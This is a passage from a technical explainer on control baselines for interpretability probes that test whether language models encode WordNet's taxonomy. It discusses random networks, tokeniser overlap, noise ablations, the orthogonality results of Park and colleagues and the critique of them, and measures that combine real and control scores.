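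A trained probe can exploit the overlap further. If its training data include *dog*, *toy dog* and many other names that end in *dog*, it can learn to place anything containing that piece among the dogs. It then places *hunting dog* approximately correctly even if the full name occurs only in the test set. Using the vector of the last piece instead of the average wouldn't help, because the last piece of *hunting dog* is *dog*. Dividing the words between training and test sets therefore doesn't remove this cue, but probing an untrained network with the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into pieces) measures how much it contributes.

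### Which part of the network is random

"Random model" can mean several things. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared five variants of the Pythia research models, at sizes between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The table lists what each variant keeps.

| Network | Same piece, same input vector | Learned input vectors | Learned layers |
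|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | yes | yes | yes |
| Trained input vectors, random layers | yes | yes | no |
| All weights redrawn at random | yes | no | no |
| Original weights before training (step 0) | yes | no | no |
| Noise as input, trained layers | no | no | yes |

For a taxonomy probe, the biggest difference among untrained baselines is whether they keep the trained input vectors or randomise all the weights. Trained input vectors can already place *owl* near *robin*, much as word2vec vectors do. If a researcher keeps them and randomises only the layers above, the baseline includes learned taxonomy, and subtracting its score from the trained model's leaves only what the upper layers add. That is reasonable to measure, but calling it the effect of training would be misleading.

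The two fully random variants differ in scale. When Heap and colleagues redrew the weights, they kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, which the step-0 weights don't share. The redrawn networks' activations were closer in size to those of the trained networks, especially in larger models. Scale can affect how well a distance probe trains. Orhan and colleagues found that their probes were sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step) and searched 20 values for each model and task. An untrained network with much smaller activations would need its own search, because a low score might otherwise mean only that the probe had trained badly.

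In the noise variant, each occurrence of a piece gets a fresh random input vector. The *dog* in *hunting dog* would no longer match the word *dog* on its own. On new words, the gap between an untrained network and this variant would therefore estimate the contribution of shared pieces. No published taxonomy study seems to have made the comparison. (Tests of right angles between concept directions sometimes randomise only the unembedding matrix.)

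Heap and colleagues used sparse autoencoders rather than probes. These rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A language model then described each feature in words, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted which pieces of text activated it. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while features from the noise variant scored near chance. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a handful of pieces, but the trained networks' features responded to a wider range in later layers.

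This result confirms that information about individual pieces survives many random layers, and an untrained network can place *hunting dog* using shared pieces alone. A taxonomy probe wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way, because it is scored against WordNet, and a description of single words isn't enough to match WordNet.

### A distance probe on 35,352 nouns

Orhan and colleagues ran the largest taxonomy experiment with an untrained baseline. Their list of 35,352 nouns includes multiword names. Where possible, they matched each synset with a word that belongs to no other synset, choosing the most frequent if several were suitable. They then dropped 9,593 leaf synsets whose words were still ambiguous. They used only nouns because a probe could otherwise raise its score by separating nouns from verbs. They measured distance by counting links along the shortest path in WordNet's graph,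 so concepts with two parents kept both.

The probe was the one with 200 output dimensions described earlier, scored only on new words. To put a fifth of every category in the test set, Orhan and colleagues used simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about accepting them. Write $C_j$ for a category, meaning a concept and everything below it, and $T$ for the test set. The search aims to make this cost small:

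$$\sum_j \bigl(|C_j \cap T| - 0.2\,|C_j|\bigr)^2$$

The search minimizes the sum, over all categories, of the squared difference between the number of the category's members in the test set and a fifth of the category's size. At each of a million steps, it moves one word into or out of the test set. It keeps the change if the sum falls. If the sum rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ shrinks as the search goes on.

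Most of the dogs therefore stay in training, including many whose names contain *dog*, so the untrained baseline is important here.

Each model's score is its best correlation across layers. This is a Spearman correlation according to the methods section, but a Pearson correlation according to the heading over the printed scores. Llama 2 scored 0.42 with 7 billion parameters and 0.415 with 13 billion. The Pythia models' scores rose with size, from 0.118 at 70 million parameters through 0.166, 0.22 and 0.27 to 0.29 at 1.4 billion. The 94-million-parameter version of Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model, scored about 0.10.

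Orhan and colleagues plot the semantic scores of untrained networks but don't give the values. The random network in their layer-by-layer plot is a Wav2Vec model, which has no word pieces, so it isn't a suitable baseline for Llama or Pythia. A second plot shows random models by size. The only untrained score they give as a number is for phonemes, the sounds that make up words. It is 0.2, compared with 0.75 for the trained speech model.

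The smallest Pythia model is a rough substitute for an untrained one. It uses the same tokeniser as the larger Pythia models, so shared word pieces can't by themselves explain the rise from 0.118 to 0.29. An untrained Pythia would probably not score above 0.118 on new words, although larger models have longer vectors, which may help the probe tell pieces apart. Llama uses a different tokeniser, but unless shared pieces are far more useful with it, most of Llama's 0.415 must come from training.

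The pattern across layers supports this. In all the trained models, the score is highest in the middle layers. Shared pieces are already present at the input, so if they accounted for the whole score, there would be little reason for it to rise through the first half of the network. Orhan and colleagues conclude that the model takes several steps to combine the pieces of a name and place the result.

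### Following the score through training

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, let researchers plot a probe's score from the untrained model onwards. The tokeniser, architecture, word list and probe stay the same, and only the amount of training changes. Orhan and colleagues plotted the WordNet score across checkpoints for a Pythia model and for the 94-million-parameter speech model. The speech model's score rose faster at first but then levelled off. They did not find that some semantic categories emerged before others, whereas in the theoretical work described earlier, broad categories come first.

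A rising curve is evidence of learning, but the model might not be learning taxonomy. A speech model that gets better at distinguishing sounds also gets better at detecting that *dog* and *hunting dog* share a word. In the speech model, the phoneme score rose first, then the WordNet score, then the grammar score, each needing roughly ten times as much training data as the one before. The early gain on WordNet could therefore be a by-product of distinguishing sounds better. Orhan and colleagues raise this possibility because of the levelling off. Comparison with an untrained network can't settle the question, since that network has learned neither sounds nor taxonomy.

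### Speech models trained on other sounds

To separate the two, Orhan and colleagues used Wav2Vec models trained on French speech, music or environmental sounds. Wav2Vec learns to fill in hidden stretches of a recording, without any text. They converted every noun on the list to synthetic English speech and trained the same distance probe on each model.

| Parameters | English | French | Music | Environmental sounds |
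|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.08 | – | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| 94 million | 0.104 | – | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| 315 million | 0.147 | 0.126 | – | – |

The 30-million-parameter music model matches the English one, even though a model trained mostly on music can't have learned that a hunting dog is a kind of dog. At 94 million parameters, the music and environmental-sound models reach about two thirds of the English score, and the French model reaches 86% of the score of the English model of its size. Orhan and colleagues conclude that most of the speech models' score comes from overlap in sound.

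Some of the controls' training data resembles English, which could make their scores too high. About 8% of the environmental recordings contain speech, and French shares many nouns with English, such as *animal* and *table*. Differences in training length could instead make control scores too low. The music and environmental models trained for 100,000 steps, while the English models with 94 million parameters trained for either 100,000 or 400,000, and the published table doesn't specify which of them scored 0.104. Part of the gap at that size may be due to longer training.

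Orhan and colleagues say that the speech models scored much lower than text models. This is true of the larger text models, but Pythia 70M, at 0.118, scores slightly below the speech model trained only on French. The comparison isn't exact, because text pieces and sounds overlap in different ways. Still, it would be hard to argue from the score alone that Pythia 70M represents WordNet's hierarchy.

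Orhan and colleagues used this control only for speech. For text, the closest equivalent would be a language model trained on French and tested on English nouns, or one trained on English text in which words had been systematically swapped. Either model would learn general ways of combining pieces of text without learning what the English words mean.

### Categories and direct links

Training on English gave a clearer advantage in a different test of the same speech models. Orhan and colleagues classified words by their nearest neighbours for each of the 187 WordNet categories with more than 100 members. They scored the classifier with F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most members of a category and rarely includes outsiders. The English model scored higher than the control trained on environmental sounds in 167 categories (89%), with an average gain of about 0.1.

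The two results are compatible because a correlation over all pairs depends mostly on words that are far apart in WordNet, while a nearest-neighbour test depends only on the closest ones. An English speech model might group the names of fish together without representing how far fish are from furniture.

The gain may not be entirely semantic. The English model also represents English sounds better than the control does, so it may be better at detecting that disease names often end in *-itis* or that many berries have *berry* in their names. Repeating the test without words that share a piece would show how much of the advantage remains. The reported p-value of about $10^{-36}$ is also too optimistic, because the 187 comparisons are far from independent. The categories are nested, so a word that counts as a mammal counts again as an animal.

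Orhan and colleagues also trained a contrastive probe, which learns who is linked to whom and ignores exact distances. For each concept $i$, it minimises

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{j \in P(i)} e^{-\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2}}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} e^{-\lVert B(h_i - h_k) \rVert^2}}$$

$P(i)$ contains the concepts one link from $i$, and $N(i)$ contains all the others. The loss falls when the linked concepts move closer to $i$ and the others move away. In the 15-concept example tree from the previous section, the probe should pull *animal*, *owl* and *robin* towards *bird* and push *flower* away. Orhan and colleagues scored the probe by how highly the true neighbours ranked among all concepts, and the English speech models again did better than the French, music and environmental ones.

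Shared words particularly affect a score based on direct links, because a compound noun is often a child of its last word, as *hunting dog* is of *dog*. The control models can also benefit from this overlap, so it can't explain the English advantage unless the English models encode the shared word more clearly. But it would inflate the score of any model compared only with chance.

### Replacing parts of the vectors with noise

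Noise can also show which part of a vector contains the taxonomic information. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) separated a vector's length from its direction. They used static word vectors, which don't depend on context, from word2vec and GloVe. The ordinary vectors were trained on about 100 billion words of news for word2vec and 840 billion words of web text for GloVe. For the taxonomic vectors, they trained both methods on 9 million words of artificial text, made by recording the words along random walks through WordNet.

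The probe was a neural classifier that received the vectors of two directly linked words and decided which was the hypernym. Every pair appeared in both orders, so always choosing the same position would score 50%. The test pairs were new, but their words could occur in training. Klubička and Kelleher randomised the vectors in three ways:

- They kept each vector's direction and drew a new length between the shortest and longest in the set.
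- They kept the length and replaced the direction with random numbers.
- They randomised both.

The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, averaged over 50 runs. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Vectors | word2vec, news | word2vec, WordNet | GloVe, web | GloVe, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.916 | 0.926 | 0.933 | 0.882 |
| Random length | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.911 | 0.844 |
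| Random direction | 0.504 | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.662 |
| Both random | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

Length alone is enough for a score of 0.662 in the GloVe vectors trained on WordNet walks, but it doesn't help in ordinary GloVe vectors. Klubička and Kelleher link this to word frequency, which often correlates with vector length, because random walks pass through some parts of the hierarchy more often than others. They state that hypernyms have longer vectors than hyponyms (the more specific words) in the taxonomic sets. However, the order in which they list the median lengths for GloVe, 2.03 and 2.67, implies the opposite, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

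Randomizing the vectors' lengths also adds noise, so a lower score doesn't prove that length contained information. The score for ordinary GloVe vectors falls by 0.022 when their lengths are randomized, although the lengths alone are useless to the probe. Giving all the vectors the same length would remove the length information without adding noise. This control would also suit a depth probe on WordNet, which reads depth from squared length after a linear map and might benefit from such a frequency effect.

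The noise in the last row can't test memorisation, so its scores of 0.500 don't show that the probe memorised nothing. If *animal* had kept one random vector throughout, the probe could have learned that *animal* is usually a hypernym. The chance-level scores suggest that the word's vector changed between training and test, as in the noise variant of Heap and colleagues.

Klubička and Kelleher did check for memorisation in another way, by giving the probe only one word of each pair. With ordinary word2vec vectors it still scored 0.850, against 0.916 with both words. The probe can therefore achieve most of its above-chance performance without comparing the two words. Given half of each word's vector, the same amount of input as one full vector, it scored 0.893, which suggests that it uses the relation between the words to some extent.

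The WordNet-trained vectors also serve as a positive control, since they come from the taxonomy itself. They score only 0.01 above the ordinary vectors with word2vec, and 0.05 below them with GloVe. Klubička and Kelleher suggest that the small artificial corpus may have lowered GloVe's score. Either way, a high score on this task doesn't show whether vectors were built from WordNet or from ordinary text.

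Randomising the vectors with noise removes part of the probe's input but leaves the correct answers unchanged, so a drop in the score helps to locate the information. A random tree measures how much the probe can memorise. A probe could lose its whole score under noise even if much of that score came from memorisation, because noise that changes from one occurrence of a word to the next removes the word identity that memorisation depends on.

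## Random categories and shuffled parents in tests of concept orthogonality

Some researchers look for a taxonomy by testing for right angles between vectors instead of measuring distances. They compute a vector for each concept from the vectors of many words, then check whether the step from a general concept to a more specific one is perpendicular to the general concept's vector. These tests need controls as much as distance probes do, because categories of unrelated words can produce the same right angles.

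### A vector for each concept

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the way a language model chooses its next word. The model turns the text so far into a context vector. Each word $y$ in its vocabulary has an unembedding vector $\gamma(y)$, and the word becomes more likely as the inner product of the two vectors grows. Adding a further vector $\ell$ to the context changes the log odds of word $y_1$ against word $y_0$ by

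$$\ell^\top \bigl(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\bigr)$$

Park and colleagues want a vector for *animal* that makes animal words more likely as a group without changing how likely *owl* is relative to *trout*. For any two animal words, the expression above must be zero, so every animal word must have the same inner product with the *animal* vector. They choose the origin so that all other words have an inner product of zero with it. They fix the vector's length so that its inner product with each animal word equals the square of that length.

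From these requirements they derive several right angles, including

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$$

The *bird* vector is therefore the *animal* vector plus a perpendicular refinement. Two siblings, such as *bird* and *fish*, should also differ in a direction perpendicular to *animal*, and the step from *animal* to *bird* should be perpendicular to the step from *organism* to *animal*.

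The first result follows directly if we take the *bird* vector to be the average of the bird words' vectors. Each bird word is an animal word, so its inner product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ is $\lVert \ell_{\text{animal}} \rVert^2$. The average has the same inner product, so subtracting $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ from it leaves a vector orthogonal to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. The same argument works for any subset of the animal words, such as those with five letters. The substantial claim is that an *animal* vector exists that has the same inner product with every animal word, including words that the researcher did not use to find it.

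### What whitening does to angles

A model's behaviour does not determine the angles between its unembedding vectors. Multiplying them all by an invertible matrix, and the context vectors by the matching inverse, keeps every probability the same but can change the angles a lot. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but a linear map that keeps the first and sends the second to (0, 1) makes them perpendicular. Anyone who claims that concepts are at right angles therefore needs to specify the coordinates.

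Park and colleagues use whitening, described earlier, which gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction:

$$g(y) = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\bigl(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\bigr)$$

The justification for whitening comes from earlier work by Park, Choe and Victor Veitch. They argued that concepts a model can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text, should be at right angles, and that whitening is a way to estimate coordinates in which they are.

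Whitening also pushes unrelated words towards right angles. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If all the whitened vectors have the same length, the squared cosines of a word with the whole vocabulary add up to the number of words divided by the number of dimensions. For Gemma 2B, with about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, this sum is 125. The average squared cosine is therefore 1/2,048, which gives a typical cosine of about 0.022 in magnitude, the same as for random directions.

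Whitening limits the average similarity between words, but related words can still be similar. If a word had 500 relatives at a cosine of 0.3, their squared cosines would account for only 45 of the 125.

When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the parent vectors were no longer perpendicular to the vectors from parent to child. They take this as support for the whitened coordinates, but the result would be the same if whitening itself had produced the right angles.

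### From WordNet words to concept vectors

For each synset, Park and colleagues collected all the words in it and below it. They added plurals, verb tenses, and capitalized and lowercase forms, then kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. The method works only for words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it can't place *Babe Ruth* under *baseball player*, an example from *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026).

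To get a concept's vector, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis. If $\mu_w$ is the average of the concept's whitened word vectors and $\Sigma_w$ their covariance, the estimate is

$$\ell_w = (u_w^\top \mu_w)\, u_w, \qquad u_w = \frac{\Sigma_w^{\dagger} \mu_w}{\lVert \Sigma_w^{\dagger} \mu_w \rVert}$$

The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which exists even for singular matrices. Park and colleagues choose a direction along which the concept's words have a high average and little spread, and use their average position along it as the vector's length. Most concepts have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so they stabilise the covariance with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method.

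They first estimated each vector from 70% of the concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it. They divided each word's inner product with the vector by the vector's squared length, so a perfect concept vector would give 1 for its own words and 0 for all others. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they randomly shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also fell to about 0. Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

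This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because it uses words that the estimate has not seen. However, forms of one word, such as *dog* and *Dog*, can again fall on both sides of the split, which raises the held-out scores of real categories. The shuffle moves each form separately, so it removes this advantage along with the meaning. Suppose that every word has three forms, that two forms of the same word have a cosine of 0.5, and that all other words are unrelated. With a plain average as the category's vector, the held-out forms in a random category of whole words would score about 0.41 instead of 0. It would be fairer to shuffle whole words, keeping all their forms together.

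### Feelings, nonsense and random vectors

In an online critique that began as *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq, Ong and colleagues argued that the right angles appear almost everywhere. They ran Park and colleagues' code on two new sets of word lists, which ChatGPT supplied. One set had a list of related words for each of six emotions, such as joy and sadness. The other had five nonsense categories, including one that began with *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly* and *cactus*.

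Park and colleagues plot every word in the plane of two concept vectors, such as *animal* and *mammal*. The emotion and nonsense words produced similar plots. Golechha and colleagues found this particularly suspicious for *joy* and *sadness*, because they expected opposites to point in opposite directions. They also replaced the unembedding matrix with random numbers, as in a model before training, and real animal categories still gave similar plots.

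Their explanation has two parts. First, if a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the words perpendicular to each other, and the right angles would hold for any invented hierarchy. Second, real models have fewer dimensions than words, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are still nearly perpendicular. The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.022 for Gemma 2B.

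They made the same objection to polytopes. Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as *mammal*, *bird*, *reptile* and *fish*, by the solid whose corners are the four concept vectors, and predict that natural alternatives form a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron. But four vectors form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which four random vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost never do, and the nonsense categories formed simplices too.

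In a forum comment, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and he added several in the second version of the paper. For polytopes, he pointed to the stronger prediction that the words of each category should gather at its corner of the polytope, though in practice they are somewhat dispersed. Random categories can satisfy this prediction for the words that define them, but not for new words, so the 30% of words held out are again the better test.

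He also objected that the emotion plot took its axes from *sadness* and from all the emotions together, without using a vector for *joy*. When he estimated one, its cosine with *sadness* was 0.22, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions. This result fits his theory better than the critics' expectation. If *joy* and *sadness* both contain an *emotion* component, their vectors should be somewhat similar, and the theory does not require opposites to cancel.

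### Why nested categories are enough

The near-orthogonality of random vectors in high dimensions doesn't alone explain why the step from a parent vector to its child vector is orthogonal to the parent. If the two vectors were unrelated random directions of equal length, the step (child minus parent) would have a cosine of −0.71 with the parent, because it includes the parent with a minus sign. The explanation also requires that the child's words are a subset of the parent's.

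Take word vectors of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another and so carry no meaning. Let a parent have $n$ words and a child have $m$ of them, and let each concept vector be the average of its words:

$$P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad C = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i$$

The inner product $P \cdot C$ has $m$ non-zero terms, each equal to $1/(nm)$, so it comes to $1/n$. The inner product $P \cdot P$ has $n$ terms of $1/n^2$, which also comes to $1/n$. Therefore

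$$P \cdot (C - P) = \frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{n} = 0$$

for any nested sets, whatever the words mean. *Toaster* and *penguin* can be the child, and *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly* and *cactus* the parent. The step from child to grandchild is also perpendicular to the step from parent to child, by the same cancellation.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the point with six letters, *a* to *f*, whose vectors are perpendicular. An invented category contains *a*, *b* and *c*, and each of these letters is a subcategory by itself. But they define the category's vector as the sum of its letters, and then the first identity fails:

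$$(a + b + c) \cdot \bigl(a - (a + b + c)\bigr) = 1 - 3 = -2$$

This corresponds to a cosine of −0.82, which is far from a right angle. With the average instead of the sum, both terms are $1/3$ and the identity holds. Their other identities, which involve differences between subcategories, hold either way. The slip doesn't undermine the argument, because Park and colleagues' estimator resembles an average.

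Six centred vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular, because they add up to zero. If they are symmetric after whitening, each pair has a cosine of −0.2. The identity for averages still holds, because the extra terms are the same in $P \cdot C$ and $P \cdot P$ and cancel.

Random word vectors are only approximately perpendicular, but they give almost the same result. If they follow a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions, $P$ and $C - P$ are statistically independent. The cosine between them therefore varies around zero as it would for two random directions, with a standard deviation of 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions, regardless of the size of the categories. This explains the result with random unembeddings.

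Using averages of trained word vectors as concept vectors also tends to put $P \cdot (C - P)$ near zero. If each of a concept's words belongs to exactly one of its children, the average of the child vectors $C$, weighted by number of words, is exactly the parent vector $P$. The weighted average of $P \cdot (C - P)$ over the children is therefore zero for any word vectors, so with plain averages only the spread around zero would be informative.

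Discriminant analysis has the same problem. If a category's words are perpendicular and of equal length, their deviations from the average are perpendicular to the average, and the method returns the average. If the words are not perpendicular but there are fewer of them than dimensions, they all have exactly the same value along some direction. The method favours such directions, although shrinkage weakens this tendency. A parent vector of this kind meets Park and colleagues' requirement on its own training words even if the category is nonsense.

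The same reasoning applies to their intervention test. They scaled the difference between two concept vectors to length 1 and added it to the context. They then computed the change in log odds between words of those two concepts (the parent pair) and between words of two subordinate concepts (the child pair). The table gives the mean changes and standard deviations over word pairs.

| Added direction | Change for the parent pair | Child pair | Change for the child pair |
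|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal, reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal, food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete, player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

These changes are inner products with the same words used to build the concept vectors. Two random categories of 100 words each, with perpendicular words of average length, would give a change of 6.4 for the parent pair and 0 on average for a child pair. The spread for the child pairs is also consistent with chance, because two random words differ by a standard deviation of 1.4 along any whitened direction. Random categories with the minimum of 50 words each would give a parent-pair change of about 9, so only the largest change clearly exceeds what meaningless categories could produce.

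### Shuffled words in nested categories

Park and colleagues' own baselines confirm the algebra. They shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which turns every WordNet concept into a random set of vectors but keeps the nesting. When they used all the words, the cosine between parent and step was close to zero for both the shuffled and the real vectors. Their appendix gives essentially the derivation above. The critics were right that, on this test, the right angles alone were no evidence of a semantic hierarchy.

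To remove the effect of nesting, Park and colleagues drew a separate sample of 70% of the words for each concept. A word in the child's sample then has a 30% chance of being missing from the parent's sample. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, but the shuffled ones did not.

With perpendicular words, we can predict the shuffled value. The samples have $0.7n$ and $0.7m$ words and share about $0.49m$, so $P \cdot C$ is still $1/n$, while $P \cdot P$ rises to $1/(0.7n)$. The cosine is then approximately

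$$\cos(C - P,\, P) \approx -\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n/m - 0.4}}$$

This gives a cosine of −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words, −0.16 for one with a quarter and −0.10 for one with a tenth. The overlap between the samples is enough to produce a cosine of −0.2 for a child with about 38% of its parent's words, even though, as Park and colleagues stress, that value is far from trivial in so many dimensions.

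The real vectors stay near zero, probably because the words of a real concept resemble one another, so two different samples of animal words give nearly the same *animal* vector. Nesting can't explain the near-zero values, because the shuffled categories have the same overlap.

That doesn't require the children to be real concepts. Suppose a parent has 200 words with no subgroups, every pair of words has a cosine of 0.1, and a child is any 80 of those words. With 70% samples and plain averages, the expected cosine is −0.05, compared with −0.21 if the words were perpendicular to each other. A random selection of animals would therefore nearly pass as a subcategory of *animal*. Drawing random children from real parents would be a useful additional control, but Park and colleagues didn't include it.

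Their comparison of siblings is better suited to that question. They computed the cosine between every pair of concept vectors. In the real data, siblings such as *mammal* and *bird* had similar vectors, and the cosines overall followed distance in WordNet. After the shuffle, parents and children remained similar because they share words, but siblings became nearly perpendicular. If the word vectors are perpendicular, a child with half of its parent's words has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent, while siblings with no words in common have a cosine of 0. Similarity between siblings is therefore harder to explain as an effect of nesting.

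### Shuffled parents

Nava and Wyart repeated the test of parent and step on Gemma's whitened unembeddings and on noise-free theoretical vectors, which came from the curve they had fitted to word counts without any language model. With a separate 70% of the words for each concept, the cosines were close to zero in both sets, though not exactly zero even for the theoretical vectors.

In the baseline, a randomly chosen concept replaced each true parent, and the cosines moved well away from zero. Park and colleagues had used the same control and concluded that high-dimensional geometry alone could not explain their result.

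A random parent usually has no words in common with the child. With perpendicular words, $P \cdot C$ is then 0 instead of $1/n$, and for a parent of $n$ words and a child of $m$ words the cosine is

$$\cos(C - P,\, P) = -\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+n}}$$

For $m = 10$ and $n = 40$, this is −0.45. The baseline would move away from zero even in an untrained model, because $C$ and $P$ are nearly perpendicular and $C - P$ contains $-P$. This is the high-dimensional effect that the control is supposed to exclude.

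The random parent also tends to differ in size from the true parent, which has at least as many words as its child. A random parent may have far fewer. If the child has 40 words and the random parent 10, the cosine is −0.89. Choosing random parents with about as many words as the true ones would remove this difference but not the one due to nesting.

The shuffled-parent test rules out the idea that any two concepts would give a right angle. It can't show that the right angle comes from meaning, because shuffling breaks the nesting and the semantic relation at the same time. Random nested categories remove the meaning but keep the nesting. Nava and Wyart's appendix also includes a control with globally shuffled vectors, which comes closer to random nested categories. Their argument that word statistics are enough to produce the pattern is based on the theoretical vectors, so it doesn't depend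 on the shuffled parents.

The table compares the controls for a parent category of 40 words and a child category of 10. The expected cosines assume perpendicular word vectors, except in the last row, where the parent is a real concept.

| Control | Expected cosine | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random nested categories, all words | 0 | None if the real cosine is also 0 |
| Random nested categories, separate 70% samples | −0.16 | Partial nesting produces the right angle |
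| Random unembeddings, real categories, all words | 0 | None if the real cosine is also 0 |
| Random parent | −0.45 | Any two concepts form a right angle |
| Random child of a real parent, separate samples | closer to 0 | Any subset of the parent would do |

The controls in the first and third rows can refute the researcher's claim. If random categories also give right angles, right angles are not evidence of a taxonomy. If random unembeddings give them, they can arise without training.

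### Estimating parent and child from separate words

A researcher could go further than Park and colleagues and use no word twice. For example, they could compute the *animal* vector from half of the animal words and the *bird* vector from only the birds in the other half. In a random category, nested or not, the two samples would then have nothing in common, so the formula for a random parent would also apply to the true parent. With 20 words for the parent and 5 for the child, the expected cosine is again −0.45.

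The cosine is hard to interpret in this test because its value for random categories depends heavily on their size. With 5,000 words for the parent and 50 for the child, it is only −0.10, which a reader might take for an approximate right angle. Real categories would not reach zero either. If every pair of words in the parent has a cosine of 0.1, separate samples of 40 words for the parent and 10 for the child give −0.19.

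Reporting $P \cdot C$ divided by $P \cdot P$ would be clearer. A ratio of 1 means a right angle, and random categories give 0 at any size. If $C$ is an average, this ratio is the average projection of the held-out bird words onto the *animal* vector, on the scale that Park and colleagues used for their 30% test. On separate words, the test for a right angle therefore tests whether the *animal* vector generalises to new bird words.

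Even that would not show that *bird* is a real subcategory, because a random selection of new animal words would do equally well. A researcher could test this by projecting new bird words and new fish words onto the *bird* vector. Under Park and colleagues' theory, the birds should score 1 and the fish 0. If *bird* were only a random selection of animals, its new members would score the same on average as other animals.

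## From control scores to a conclusion

After running the controls, a researcher has to turn the real score and one or more control scores into a claim about the model. The size of that claim depends on the formula that combines the scores, and none of the usual formulas gives the fraction of the taxonomy that the model contains.

### One gap, several sizes

Limisiewicz and Mareček's ordinary distance probe scored 0.816 on WordNet and 0.242 on random trees. The difference, 0.574, is the selectivity. We could also divide it by the WordNet score, which gives 0.70, or by the largest possible gain over the control, 1 − 0.242, which gives 0.76. The table also includes their orthogonal probe.

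| | Ordinary probe | Orthogonal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Real score | 0.816 | 0.803 |
| Control score | 0.242 | 0.220 |
| Difference | 0.574 | 0.583 |
| Share of the real score | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Share of the possible gain over the control | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The orthogonal probe does better on the difference and on the share of the real score, but worse on the share of the possible gain. These gaps are about the size of the variation between runs, but they show that the choice of measure can change which probe looks better.

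Some researchers prefer to square the correlation, because the square is the share of variance that a straight line accounts for. Squaring both scores before comparing them raises the share of the real score from 0.70 to 0.91. The share of the possible gain is calculated as if a probe could reach 1, but ties in the tree usually keep the maximum lower. With a maximum of 0.95, the ordinary probe's share would be 0.81 instead of 0.76.

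These scores are correlations, not counts of links or categories, so a score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the model contains 70% of the taxonomy. In the 15-concept example tree, a model that just separated plants from animals scored 0.97 on the leaves, although it captured only one of the tree's seven forks.

Subtraction also assumes that the real score is the sum of a contribution from the model and a contribution from the probe's memorization. With few enough words, a probe fits any tree exactly on its training words, so the difference between the real and control scores on those words is 0 even if the model's vectors reproduce the taxonomy perfectly.

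### Error reduction

A related measure compares errors instead of scores. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, call it probe error reduction:

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

They trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 3,527 cities from the vectors of their names. For the control, they permuted the answers, so that *Paris* might get the coordinates of *Lima*, and retrained the probe. They did this ten times and averaged the control errors. The measure is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that matches the control, and negative for one that does worse. If we treat 1 minus the correlation as an error, Limisiewicz and Mareček's scores give 1 − 0.184/0.758 = 0.76, the same value as the share of the possible gain.

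Real errors have the advantage of being in units. With a neural-network probe, word2vec's vectors reduced the error on cities by 67%, the best result of the six models. Yet the probes' average errors were generally 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, which is accurate enough to get the continent right but not much more. For a taxonomy, readers could similarly use the average error in links to see whether a probe confuses owls with robins or owls with tables.

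A model can score well on this measure because its control error is high. When Liétard and colleagues used a linear probe to predict the populations of countries, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of the six models, 0.372. It also had the largest error on the real task, but its control error was even larger. A probe that overfits permuted answers can do worse on new items than one that always predicts the average, so a high control error may be a sign of poor training.

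Results also depend on the error measure. Halving every error gives a reduction of 0.5 in mean absolute error but 0.75 in mean squared error. Liétard and colleagues used kilometres for location and squared errors for population, so their figures for the two tasks aren't comparable.

Their control has little to do with memorisation, because they scored it on data kept out of training. In a third task, predicting whether two countries share a border, every model's control accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52, about what guessing would give.

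### How many controls a p-value needs

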